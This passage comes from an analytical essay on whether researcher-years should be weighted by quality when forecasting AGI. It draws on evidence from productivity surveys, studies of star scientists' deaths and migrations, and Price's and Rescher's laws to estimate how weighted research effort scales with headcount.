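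Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Adjusting for narrower fields and other characteristics reduced this ratio to about 29. That is still well above the tenfold gap among software engineers in the 1968 experiment, although the paper describes the two gaps as similar in scale.

The power law at the top has an exponent of 2 to 3, but this is on a different scale from Lotka's exponent of 2. Lotka's exponent describes the number of authors with exactly *n* papers, while this one describes the number of researchers above a given level. When Lotka's law is also expressed as the number above a given level, its exponent is 1, so doubling the level halves the number of people above it. With an exponent of 2 to 3, doubling the level reduces that number to between a quarter and an eighth. Extreme researchers are therefore much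 rarer in these estimates than under Lotka's law.

The estimates depend on professors' beliefs about their own productivity. If everyone overrated themselves by the same factor, the ratios would not change, but if the most productive professors overrated themselves most, the ratios would be too large. Random error would also inflate them. If half of the variance in log productivity were error, a true ratio of about 11 would appear as 29. It is reassuring that the estimates correlate with actual publications and citations, and that the 3% of invited professors who answered the survey resembled the rest in their publications and grants. Still, the offers were hypothetical, and the paper treats its figures as plausible upper bounds.

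A more serious problem for weighting people is that the method can't separate fixed ability from accumulated advantage. A professor with excellent doctoral students and a well-run laboratory will get more out of an extra dollar, and the model attributes this to $\alpha$. The paper also finds that each standard deviation improvement in a professor's record of grants and publications is associated with 5–10% more resources than their productivity warrants. This makes the Matthew effect in resources look small, but past advantages may already have raised the productivity estimates used as the benchmark.

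### Evidence from grants and moves

Grant competitions come closer to an experiment, because applicants just above and just below the funding line are almost equally good, and which of them wins is close to chance. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared these two groups in 2018 and found that narrow winners later accumulated more than twice as much funding as narrow losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap partly to winners having more resources for further applications and partly to losers no longer applying. Much of the inequality in funding can therefore start with luck.

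More funding did not reliably lead to better research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The losers received $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years, after which the difference disappeared. Yet a larger share of the losers' papers were among the most cited in their field and year. This doesn't show that rejection helps, because the weaker losers may have given up research, which would raise the average of those who remained. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners later attracted more research income but otherwise had much the same academic output as losers. However, women who won gained more citations than women who lost.

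*The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that productivity correlates with a researcher's current academic environment. This could mean that departments affect productivity, or that good departments hire productive people. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compared researchers who moved with similar colleagues from the same department, rank and doctoral cohort who stayed. Moving had almost no effect on productivity or citations, which suggests that much of a researcher's productivity doesn't depend on their department. But the average effect would also be close to zero if moving to a more prestigious department helped and moving to a less prestigious one hurt.

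### How much weight can a person get?

The evidence supports weighting researchers unequally, but less unequally than their output would suggest. A laboratory head's output includes the work of assistants and doctoral students, whose years are already in the researcher-year total. Weighting the head by the laboratory's output would count that work twice.

No study measures what share of the remaining inequality comes from the person. The weak effects of grants and moves suggest a large share, but the reliance on professors' beliefs and the advantages hidden in $\alpha$ suggest a smaller one. Half of the variance in log productivity seems a reasonable working figure, though it is a judgement. Counting only that half would reduce the 90–10 ratio from 29 to about 11.

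The table compares this figure with the alternatives. It assumes lognormal distributions throughout and sets the median researcher's weight at 1.

| Basis for the weight | 90–10 ratio | Weight needed to be in the top 1% | Top 10%'s share of weighted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* alone | 3.2 | 2.9 | 21% |
| *Q* times number of papers | 8.8 | 7.2 | 33% |
| Productivity beliefs, after adjustment | 29 | 21 | 51% |
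| Productivity beliefs, half of the variance personal | 11 | 9 | 36% |

*Q* alone probably gives too little inequality, because it leaves out how much people publish and is based on physicists whose careers had lasted at least 20 years. The unreduced productivity beliefs probably give too much. A 90–10 ratio between 3 and 11 is defensible for differences between people, as distinct from their circumstances. Even at the top of that range, only about one researcher in 150 would deserve a weight of ten, far fewer than the one in ten in the toy field.

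Weights for named individuals need a further discount for luck, especially for those with short records. Under Sinatra and colleagues' variance estimates, *Q* accounts for about half of the variation in average log citations over five papers and about 82% over 20 papers. If a researcher's first five papers suggest a *Q* four times the median, the best estimate of their true *Q* is only about twice the median.

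## What happens to a field when it gains or loses a leading scientist?

Giving a scientist a weight of ten implies that a field would lose about ten times as much from that scientist's departure as from an ordinary scientist's. Publication records can't confirm this, because they show what people did, not what their colleagues would have done without them. Economists instead study the sudden deaths of leading scientists and the political upheavals that have moved large numbers of them from one country to another. They treat these as natural experiments because they change who works in a field for reasons that have little to do with how well the field was doing.

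### The Ortega hypothesis

Long before the experiments, the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole called this the Ortega hypothesis and attacked it in a 1972 article in *Science*. They found that even minor physics papers disproportionately cited the work of eminent physicists. If ordinary physicists had laid the groundwork for everyone else, their papers should have been cited often too. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

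In 2010, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff ran a similar test on papers from the life, health, physical and social sciences. Highly cited papers referred to earlier highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did, which they took as evidence against the Ortega hypothesis.

Both tests rely on reference lists, which are an incomplete record of influence. MacRoberts and MacRoberts objected in 1987 that authors omit much of the work that influenced them. Routine contributions are probably the most likely to be left out, and famous scientists get disproportionate credit (the Matthew effect). Even a complete list would show only whose work scientists used, not whether they could have managed with someone else's. For example, every chemist might cite one eminent colleague's measurement of a constant, even if another laboratory would have published the same value a year later.

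### Average output and marginal loss

A star's average output is what the star produces in a typical year. The marginal loss is how much less the whole field produces if the star is gone. The two differ because other people respond to the star's presence or absence. For a scientist *s*,

$$\Delta_s = y_s + c_s - r_s$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the marginal loss and $y_s$ is the scientist's own output. The term $c_s$ is the extra output that other people produce because of the scientist's ideas, advice or training. The last term, $r_s$, is the output that others add once the scientist is gone, including the work of whoever takes over the job.

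Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 2020 that a rival would have proved in 2022. The whole theorem counts toward the mathematician's average output, but the field gained only two years. Those two years matter to a forecaster estimating when a field will reach some goal, so the weight on a researcher-year should follow the marginal loss. The Coles' evidence is about something closer to $y_s$ and provides little information about $c_s$ or $r_s$.

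### Sudden deaths

The best-known estimates of $c_s$ come from *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang 2008; journal version 2010). *Superstar Extinction* starts with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5% of the academic life scientists in the United States. Scientists qualified through large grants, many citations or patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or early-career prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The average star was 57 and had published about 140 papers.

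The team then followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors who held posts at American medical schools. They matched almost every one with a coauthor of a living star, choosing someone with a similar career age, publication record and history of collaboration. They compared how the two groups' output changed after the star's death, weighting each paper by how often other papers cited its journal.

After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The gap grew slowly, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of closing. The effect disappeared in a test that gave the comparison group invented dates of death.

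Close and recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than others, so disrupted joint projects can't be the whole explanation. The loss also didn't depend on the star's connections to grant committees. Overlap in subject mattered more. The quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost about 17% by the regression coefficients, and the rest about 6.5%. Coauthors of the most-cited stars also lost more than coauthors of other stars, roughly 11% against 3%, though the difference was only marginally significant. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

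The average star had 47 coauthors in the sample, so an 8% loss in their output equals the output of nearly four coauthors, or about two and a half if papers written with the star are excluded. The star's own career total was 1.6 times that of the average coauthor, who was about eight years younger. The coauthors' combined loss may therefore have exceeded the loss of the star's own papers. This estimate is on the high side because it can count the same lost joint paper for several coauthors. It also leaves out everyone who never worked with the star.

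### Who moves in afterwards

Studying only a star scientist's coauthors leaves out important effects on the rest of the subfield. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the subfields that stars left behind when they died. Its title paraphrases the physicist Max Planck, who thought that new scientific truths win when their opponents die.

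This time the sample contained 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, 41% of them suddenly. The team took every paper from the last five years of a star's life that listed the star as last author, usually the head of the laboratory. A search algorithm then used keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers related to each one. The team treated each resulting cluster as a subfield and compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones around stars who were still alive.

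After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total still grew by an estimated 5.2%, although the margin of error includes zero.

The extra papers were not minor ones. The change in the number of papers by non-collaborators depended strongly on how often other scientists eventually cited them:

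| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer ideas and on literature from outside it. Few of the stars could have kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a National Institutes of Health grant panel and another three had recently edited a journal. The team thinks a dominant figure's presence was enough to discourage outsiders. Entry was greatest where the star had been especially eminent. It was weaker where the subfield was tightly knit or the star's former collaborators controlled much of its funding, though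 these contrasts were less certain.

These figures don't show that stars hold their fields back, because Azoulay and colleagues removed the star's own papers from every count. A 5.2% rise in everyone else's papers would make up for the star's missing papers only if the star had written less than about 5% of the subfield's total. The newcomers also came from elsewhere in science, and the subfield's figures leave out whatever they would otherwise have published there. The collaborators' 21% fall within the star's subfield probably overstates their loss too, because coauthors in the earlier study lost only about 8% of their total output. Many seem to have simply changed topics.

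The stars' ages limit the result further. They died at 61 on average, and a year of work at that age may be worth less to a field than a year at 35. According to the 2008 study, no experiment can reveal how much the field gained from the star in the decades before. Still, the results show that $r_s$ can be large, since within five years non-collaborators had fully replaced the papers that the star's circle no longer wrote.

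### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

After the Nazi government took power in 1933, it dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics from German universities. According to Onozuka's Japanese summary of the research, between 13% and 18% of the researchers lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. The dismissed researchers included several Nobel laureates and were on average more accomplished than those who stayed. Some departments lost over half their staff while others at the same university lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger could therefore compare departments that lost many researchers with those that lost few or none.

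In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who kept their posts published no less after losing colleagues, even outstanding ones. But an earlier version of the work, in his doctoral thesis, *Education and Mobility* (Waldinger, 2008), found that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Both are higher than the 8% among American life scientists, though the circumstances were hardly comparable, and the Americans had far more coauthors left to work with.

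Doctoral students suffered more than professors did. Another version of the paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, reported that the quality of the local faculty mattered greatly for students but did not affect professors' output, perhaps because professors had networks outside their university. According to Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, students in departments that had lost good professors were less likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and had worse job prospects. A weight based on a star's papers, or even on the coauthors' papers, misses this effect on students, whose careers may last for decades after the star has left.

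In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared Nazi Germany's dismissals of scientists with the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. A 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of a 10% loss of buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. Losing a star did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists.

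A star scientist attracts colleagues, which makes the star more valuable to a department than to a field. If a great physicist draws three good colleagues to Göttingen, Göttingen gains three physicists and other universities lose three. World physics benefits only if the four do better work together. Most of the scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany emigrated, and many could continue their research abroad, so Germany's loss was much larger than the loss to science. An AGI forecast concerns progress anywhere in the world, so it should not use a quality weight derived from effects on departments.

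### The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians

The clearest case of a field gaining leading scientists followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in relative isolation and was particularly strong in some specialities, so American mathematicians in those specialities suddenly faced many new competitors, while others faced hardly any. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared these two groups in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

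American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' work published less than before. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

The newcomers seem to have displaced almost as much work as they added, the reverse of the replacement that followed the deaths. The likely cause is a fixed number of university posts and limited space in journals. If a department has one vacancy, hiring a brilliant applicant adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. But fixed posts and journal space also limit how many papers can be published, so the count could stay flat while the mathematics got better. Crowding out should also be weaker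 in a field whose jobs and funding are growing quickly, as they have been in AI.

Borjas and Doran later studied the mathematicians who stayed behind in the former Soviet Union. In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), they found that people working on the same topics competed strongly, so mathematicians benefited when a rival left but suffered when they lost a first-rate collaborator. American life scientists showed the same pattern when a star died, even though mathematicians, unlike life scientists, need no laboratories and tend to work alone or in very small groups.

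### Helpful scientists and missing mathematicians

Some productive scientists don't improve their colleagues' work. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl separated productivity from helpfulness, which he measured by how often other scientists thanked a person in their papers' acknowledgements. He examined the coauthors of 149 scientists who had died. After a very helpful scientist died, coauthors published as many papers as before, but of lower quality. The death of a productive scientist who had not been helpful did not affect coauthors' output. Critical comments and advice mattered more than sharing materials or doing technical work.

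Two scientists with identical publication records can therefore deserve different weights, and a list of the most-cited researchers will leave out some of the people whose loss would harm the field most. Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure, since authors may thank powerful people out of politeness, but that would tend to weaken the contrast Oettl found rather than create it.

While deaths and migrations affect scientists who already have careers, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), studied people who might never have entered the field. They traced 4,711 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, and compared their scores with their later work. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical papers and 4.5% more citations. Solving one more problem, worth seven points, corresponded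 to about 20% more papers and 36% more citations.

Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to become mathematicians than those from rich countries with the same score, and participants from low-income countries produced about a third fewer papers. Because the teenagers had shown equal talent before their careers began, accumulated advantage can't explain the link between scores and later output as easily as it can for established professors. Agarwal and Gaule describe exceptional talent as irreplaceable and argue that mathematics loses the theorems these contestants would have proved.

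The evidence that mathematics loses when medallists choose other careers is weaker than the evidence that medallists are talented. A medallist who becomes a banker proves no theorems, but somebody else takes the post they might have held. After the Soviet influx, the total number of papers hardly depended on who held the posts. The loss must therefore be in the quality of the work, above all in results that the replacement could not have reached.

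### Turning losses into weights

Replacement makes a star's marginal loss smaller than their output, but this does not automatically reduce their weight. Ordinary researchers are replaceable too, and the weight is a ratio between the two losses:

$$w_s=\frac{\Delta_s}{\Delta_o}$$

where $\Delta_o$ is the marginal loss from removing an ordinary researcher. Imagine that a star has a 50% chance of solving a certain problem this year, and that each of nine ordinary researchers has a 5% chance, independently of the others. Judged by their own chances of success, the star is worth ten ordinary researchers.

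| Who works on the problem | Chance that somebody solves it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 68.5% | – |
| All but the star | 37.0% | 31.5 points |
| All but one ordinary researcher | 66.8% | 1.7 points |

Measured by how much the chance of success falls when one researcher is removed, the star is worth 19 ordinary researchers. The star would often have solved the problem that an ordinary researcher solves, while the reverse happens much less often. With 90 ordinary researchers instead of nine, removing the star would reduce the chance of success by only half a percentage point, because crowding makes everyone easier to replace, but the ratio would still be 19. The exponent λ, which allows for duplicated work, already covers this general effect, so the weight should reflect only how much harder stars are to replace than ordinary researchers.

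Nobody has measured how the effects of losing a leading scientist differ from those of losing an ordinary one. Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of unremarkable coauthors to have smaller effects than the deaths of stars, because coauthors of the less-cited stars lost little, but they did not test this. However, later evidence on newcomers suggests that an eminent scientist may discourage outsiders in a way that an ordinary one does not.

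The experiments also don't show what would happen if a field lost all its stars. In the example, the losses from removing each researcher separately add up to about 46 points, but removing all ten would lose the full 68.5. The sum is smaller because researchers who can stand in for one another look dispensable when they are removed one at a time. The Coles' suggestion that science could manage with fewer scientists has the same weakness, since many people who are individually dispensable may be indispensable as a group. The problem affects any comparison between years, because a field gains or loses whole cohorts of researchers at once.

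The choice between average and marginal contributions matters less for a very hard problem, because two people are unlikely to solve it in the same year. If the star's chance of success in a year is 5% and an ordinary researcher's is 0.5%, losing the star reduces the field's chance of success that year 10.5 times as much as losing the ordinary researcher, close to the 10-to-1 ratio of their own chances. If AGI was a remote prospect for most of the period since 1956, weights based on researchers' own expected output are a reasonable start. The main corrections would be to raise the weights of those who trained and advised others, and to lower the weights of those whose prominence kept rival approaches out.

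## Does the number of leading researchers grow only as the square root of the field?

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the total. The top 10 would write half the papers in a field of 100 authors, and the top 100 would in a field of 10,000. If progress depends mainly on these prolific authors, quality-weighted effort might also grow as the square root of headcount, which would make the exponent *b* 0.5. If headcount grew by 11.4% a year, the rate Davidson used for AI, quality-weighted effort would then grow by only 5.5% a year.

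The square-root rule is older than the counting of papers. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau applied it to the size of a governing elite in *The Social Contract*, and some people call it "Rousseau's law" after him, as the mathematician Ronald Rousseau noted in *Price and Rousseau* (2002).

### From Lotka's law to the square root

Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, derived the square-root law from Lotka's. Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with at least *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*. If we rank the authors from the most prolific down, the second has about half as many papers as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. The top *r* authors together have

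$$R(r)\approx C\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1r\right)\approx C\,(\ln r+0.58)$$

papers, where $C$ is the number written by the top author. For a large field, the 0.58 matters little, so all $N$ authors together have about $C\ln N$ papers. Half of that is $C\ln\sqrt N$, which is what the top $\sqrt N$ authors have.

The same reasoning works for other shares. With 10,000 authors, the top 10 should write a quarter of the papers (10,000 to the power 0.25 is 10), and the top 1,000 should write three-quarters. Egghe and Rousseau (1986) proved in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law* that this general version is exactly true only if the papers of the top *r* authors add up to a constant times log *r*. No real field can satisfy this condition, because log 1 is zero and the most prolific author would have no papers. The law can therefore be at best an approximation.

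### How many papers does the top author have?

How good the approximation is depends on the most prolific author. In a field of 10,000 authors that follows Lotka's law, about 6,080 have a single paper, and we should expect one author to have some 6,000 papers or more. Nobody has written that many. A more realistic version of the law stops where it predicts just one author with exactly that number of papers, which happens at 78 (6,080 divided by 78² is 1). The number of authors who write half the papers then changes a great deal:

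| Papers by the top author | Papers in the whole field | Authors who write half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 56,500 | 103 |
| 600 | 42,400 | 320 |
| 78 | 30,000 | 840 |

The square-root law is almost exact in the first row and wrong by a factor of eight in the last. All three fields follow Lotka's law up to the cut-off, so testing the bottom of the distribution could not distinguish them. Egghe and Rousseau found that, in general, it takes about $N^{0.75}$ authors to produce half the papers with the lower cut-off. For a field of 10,000 this gives 1,000, somewhat more than the direct count of 840.

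Price knew that the strict law gave impossibly high totals for the most prolific authors. Among a million authors, the top one would have about 600,000 papers, whereas the highest total he knew of was the 3,904 attributed to T. D. A. Cockerell, an entomologist at the University of Colorado. He concluded that a steeper distribution fit real data better, with the number of authors with at least *n* papers falling roughly as 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*.

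In this steeper distribution, the number of leading researchers grows in proportion to the size of the field, not as its square root. Two-thirds of the authors have one paper, a sixth have two, and the remaining sixth write exactly half of all the papers, whatever the size of the field. That sixth is about 1,670 people in a field of 10,000 authors and about 167,000 in a field of a million.

As a field grows, the share of authors who write half the papers settles to a constant for any distribution with a finite average, including the lognormal. The square-root law holds only if the average number of papers per author keeps rising without limit, and careers are too short for that to happen.

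### Tests of the law

Lotka's data contradict the square-root law. For his 6,891 chemists, the law predicts that the 83 most prolific (the square root of 6,891) would have half the entries. They had only about 19%, and it took roughly 600 chemists to reach half. For his physicists, the law predicts that 36 people would have half the contributions, but even the top 10%, or 132 people, had only 44%.

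Later tests did not support the law either. Price himself co-wrote a 1976 paper with Paul Allison and others on the difficulties of interpreting and applying Lotka's law. Nicholls (1988), in *Price's square root law*, examined the law's empirical validity. According to Egghe and Rousseau's textbook, these two papers showed that the square-root law was "too simple". Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out the probability distribution that would make the law exactly true, but found no empirical support for that distribution as a model of how many papers scientists publish.

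Price's law also depends on how a field's boundaries are drawn. The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) observes that the law, unlike the rule that 20% of authors write 80% of the papers, stops holding when the population is extended. Suppose that physics and chemistry each have 10,000 authors with identical publication records, and that 100 people in each field write half its papers. If the two fields are combined, 200 people out of 20,000 write half the papers, but the law predicts about 141. It therefore cannot be true of both fields separately and of the two combined. Anyone who wanted to apply the law to AI would first have to decide whether AI includes robotics and statistics, and that decision would change the predicted size of the elite for no scientific reason.

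Another problem is that careers differ in length. Price cited a study he had done with Gürsey, which found that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they keep publishing. Perhaps two-thirds publish only once. So even if the square-root law held for lifetime papers, it would exaggerate how unequal researcher-years are.

### Rescher's grades of quality

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a more ambitious claim that does not depend on who writes the papers. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he argued that the better a class of results is, the more slowly it grows. In his later chapter *Quality Retardation* (Rescher, 2006), he wrote that higher-quality elites are "not just increasingly exclusive but slower growing as well".

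If $Q$ is the total number of results, Rescher's scale assigns a smaller power of $Q$ to each higher grade and the logarithm of $Q$ to first-rate results. The last column shows how much each grade grows when a field's total output rises from 10,000 results to a million:

| Grade | Number of results grows as | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All results | $Q$ | 100-fold |
| A higher grade | $Q^{0.75}$ | 32-fold |
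| A still higher grade | $Q^{0.5}$ | 10-fold |
| First-rate | $\log Q$ | 1.5-fold |

Returns diminish much faster under a logarithmic rule than under a square-root rule. At 10,000 results, a 10% rise in total output raises the logarithm by about 1% and the square root by 4.9%. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, points out that the two rules are not mathematically equivalent, but they are easy to mix up. A review of one of Rescher's later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes knowledge as growing with the logarithm of information, but then says that doubling knowledge requires four times as much information, which is the square-root rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a field with 10,000 results would need 100 million to double its knowledge.

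Rescher reached the logarithm by comparing two trends. According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post on logarithmic returns for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher began with the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. If resources $R$ grow at a rate $g$ from a starting level $R_0$, and science makes $k$ first-rate discoveries a year, then after $t$ years

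$$R=R_0e^{gt},\qquad F=kt=\frac{k}{g}\ln\frac{R}{R_0}$$

where $F$ is the number of first-rate discoveries since the start. Every doubling of resources yields the same number of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* puts the same relationship in terms of information: the more a field already has, the less knowledge each further piece adds.

Wagner-Döbler found some evidence for the pattern in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, where higher grades grew more slowly. The logarithm fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better. Cotton-Barratt adds that US approvals of new drugs have grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. He derived the logarithm independently by modelling a field with many unrelated problems of widely differing difficulty, in which researchers solve the easiest first. He expects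 it to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower.

But the scale depends on how one identifies a first-rate result. Rescher estimates a result's importance partly from its citations and the space it gets in the subject's literature. The Notre Dame review objects that people may cite a theory often in order to discredit it, and that a rarely used tool may be more important than a common one if nothing else can do its job. Rescher can avoid these objections by appealing to an ideal textbook that gives every result the space it deserves, but then somebody has to judge importance before measuring it. Cotton-Barratt also doubts whether the number of first-rate contributors, which Wagner-Döbler counted, is a good measure of progress.

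The standard for "first-rate" can also tighten as a field grows. Prize committees award a fixed number of prizes a year, and a history has room for perhaps a few dozen names per decade. If first-rate discoveries are the ones that get into such a list, their number will grow linearly over time, however many important discoveries are made. Wagner-Döbler's study found constant or even increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in nineteenth-century mathematics, which are not limited in this way.

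For a forecast of AGI, a more direct objection is that shrinking researcher-years to match Rescher's law would count diminishing returns twice. Rescher's law describes how much a field gets out of its effort, whereas *b* describes how much effort a given headcount provides. Diminishing returns would produce Rescher's pattern even if every researcher were equally good, and Davidson's method already includes them because each of his trials is a proportional increase in effort.

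### Does a heavy tail slow the growth of effort?

Even if Price's law were correct, despite the evidence against it, it would not imply that effort grows as the square root of headcount. In a field of 10,000 authors who have written 30,000 papers, with each paper credited to one author, the top 100 would have written half of the papers, an average of 150 each. If the field grew to a million authors who still averaged three papers, the total would be three million, and the top 1,000 would have written half of them, an average of 1,500 each. The elite would be ten times as large and each member would have written ten times as many papers, so the elite's total output would have grown a hundredfold, the same as the headcount.

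For *b* to be 0.5, the output of each elite author would have to stay fixed at 150 papers. In a field of a million authors, the top 1,000 would then have 150,000 papers, half of the field's 300,000. This is impossible, since every author counted has at least one paper.

Under Price's law, the number of elite authors grows slowly because the number of papers needed to qualify rises with the size of the field. In a field of 10,000 authors that strictly follows Lotka's law, the 103 who write half the papers have at least about 58 each. In a field of a million, about 1,040 authors write half the papers, and the least prolific of them has about 580. If the cutoff stays at 58 papers, the larger field has over 10,000 leading authors, a hundred times as many as the smaller one.

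We can state the general result without any particular distribution. Let $X_i$ be the contribution of researcher $i$, drawn from a distribution with mean $\mu$. The expected total for $N$ researchers is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_i\right]=N\mu$$

If newcomers come from the same distribution as those already in the field, doubling the headcount doubles the expected total output, however unequal the distribution, provided its mean is finite. A heavier tail makes the actual total less predictable, especially in a small field, where it may depend on the presence of a single exceptional researcher, but it does not slow growth. Without a finite mean, as under a strict inverse-square law, the exponent *b* would be slightly above 1.

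A value of *b* below 1 therefore needs an assumption about who joins. Price gave the example of a population made up of the million highest-ranked individuals, where adding the next million in the ranking raises the total by only about 5% (log 2 divided by log 1,000,000). He was thinking mainly of collections such as libraries, where a librarian can buy the most-used books first. By the same logic, he estimated that an index of the 1,573 most prominent scientific journals, out of about 26,000, would capture 72% of the citations.

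Price's example uses Lotka's distribution, as the square-root law does. Growth is slow in the example because people join strictly in order of rank, so even the best newcomer is worse than everyone already there. A field that recruited this way would have a *b* far below 1. To get exactly the square root, the *n*th recruit would need a weight of about 1/√*n*, so the 100th would be worth 1/10 as much as the first, and the 10,000th 1/100 as much. Nobody can rank people's future contributions that precisely when hiring, but a milder version of the premise is plausible if the most talented and motivated people tend to enter first.

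A fixed supply of exceptional people would also reduce *b*. If only 100 people in the world could make a major contribution to AI and all of them had already joined the field, further growth would add no more stars. But weighted effort would eventually grow almost as fast as headcount again, as in the toy field with a single star, unless ordinary recruits contributed close to nothing.

### Counting only the best

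One measure does grow slowly even if every cohort is equally talented, namely the contribution of the single best researcher. A bigger field will probably have a better best researcher, but a field twice as large will not usually have one twice as good. If the share of researchers above a level $x$ falls as $1/x^a$, the best of $N$ is likely to be near the level that one researcher in $N$ exceeds. The expected maximum is then

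$$\mathbb E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_N)]\approx k\,N^{1/a}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $a$ is greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, the best researcher's contribution grows as the square root of headcount. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* found exponents between 2 and 3 at the top of its distribution. For comparison, the first column of results below uses the lognormal curve that fitted the Brazilian fellowship holders. Contributions are in multiples of the median researcher's.

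| Researchers | Best, lognormal | Best, power law with exponent 3 | Best, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 23 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 107 | 1,250 |

The expected total grows a hundredfold from each row to the next in all three cases. The best researcher's contribution grows at most tenfold, and under the lognormal it only doubles or triples.

So a *b* of 0.5 is correct if the tail has an exponent of 2 and nobody except the best researcher matters. The second condition is hard to defend. Even in the most unequal case in the table, the best of a million researchers supplies less than 0.1% of the expected total. Counting only that person makes sense for a contest in which each country sends one competitor. But when many people work on a hard problem, the field succeeds if anybody does. If researcher $i$ has a small chance $p_i$ of solving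 it this year, independently of the others, the field's chance is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

as long as the sum is also small. This is a total, so it grows with headcount if the newcomers are as good as their predecessors.

Even if only exceptional researchers could have the insights that AGI requires, so that $p_i$ is practically zero for everyone else, that would be a reason to ignore most of the headcount, not to take its square root. If one researcher in 900 contributes at least ten times as much as the median, as under the lognormal curve, a field of 10,000 would have about 11 such people and a field of a million about 1,100.

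## Does average ability fall as a field expands?

A field that hires the ablest people first must hire less able people as it grows, so its average ability falls. This selection effect could make quality-weighted effort grow more slowly than headcount, which Price's law alone could not do. The size of the effect depends on how much people differ in ability and how closely hiring follows ability.

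### A worked case

Suppose that research ability has a lognormal distribution across the workforce, and that research always takes the ablest workers. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of log ability. If research employs a fraction $p$ of all workers, the average ability of researchers, in multiples of the median worker's, is

$$\bar a(p)=e^{\sigma^2/2}\,\frac{\Phi(\sigma-z_p)}{p}$$

Here $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a worker needs to enter research, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a $\sigma$ of 1, the average researcher is 30 times as able as the median worker when research employs 0.1% of the workforce, and 15 times as able when it employs 1%. Between these two cases, headcount grows tenfold and average ability halves, so weighted effort grows fivefold and *b* is 0.70.

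| σ | 90–10 ratio in the workforce | Average ability, top 0.1% | Average ability, top 1% | Growth of weighted effort | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 7.1-fold | 0.85 |
| 1 | 13 | 30 | 15 | 5.0-fold | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 47 | 172 | 63 | 3.7-fold | 0.56 |

For *b* to be 0.5, $\sigma$ would have to be about 1.7, which would make a worker at the 90th percentile more than 80 times as able as one at the 10th.

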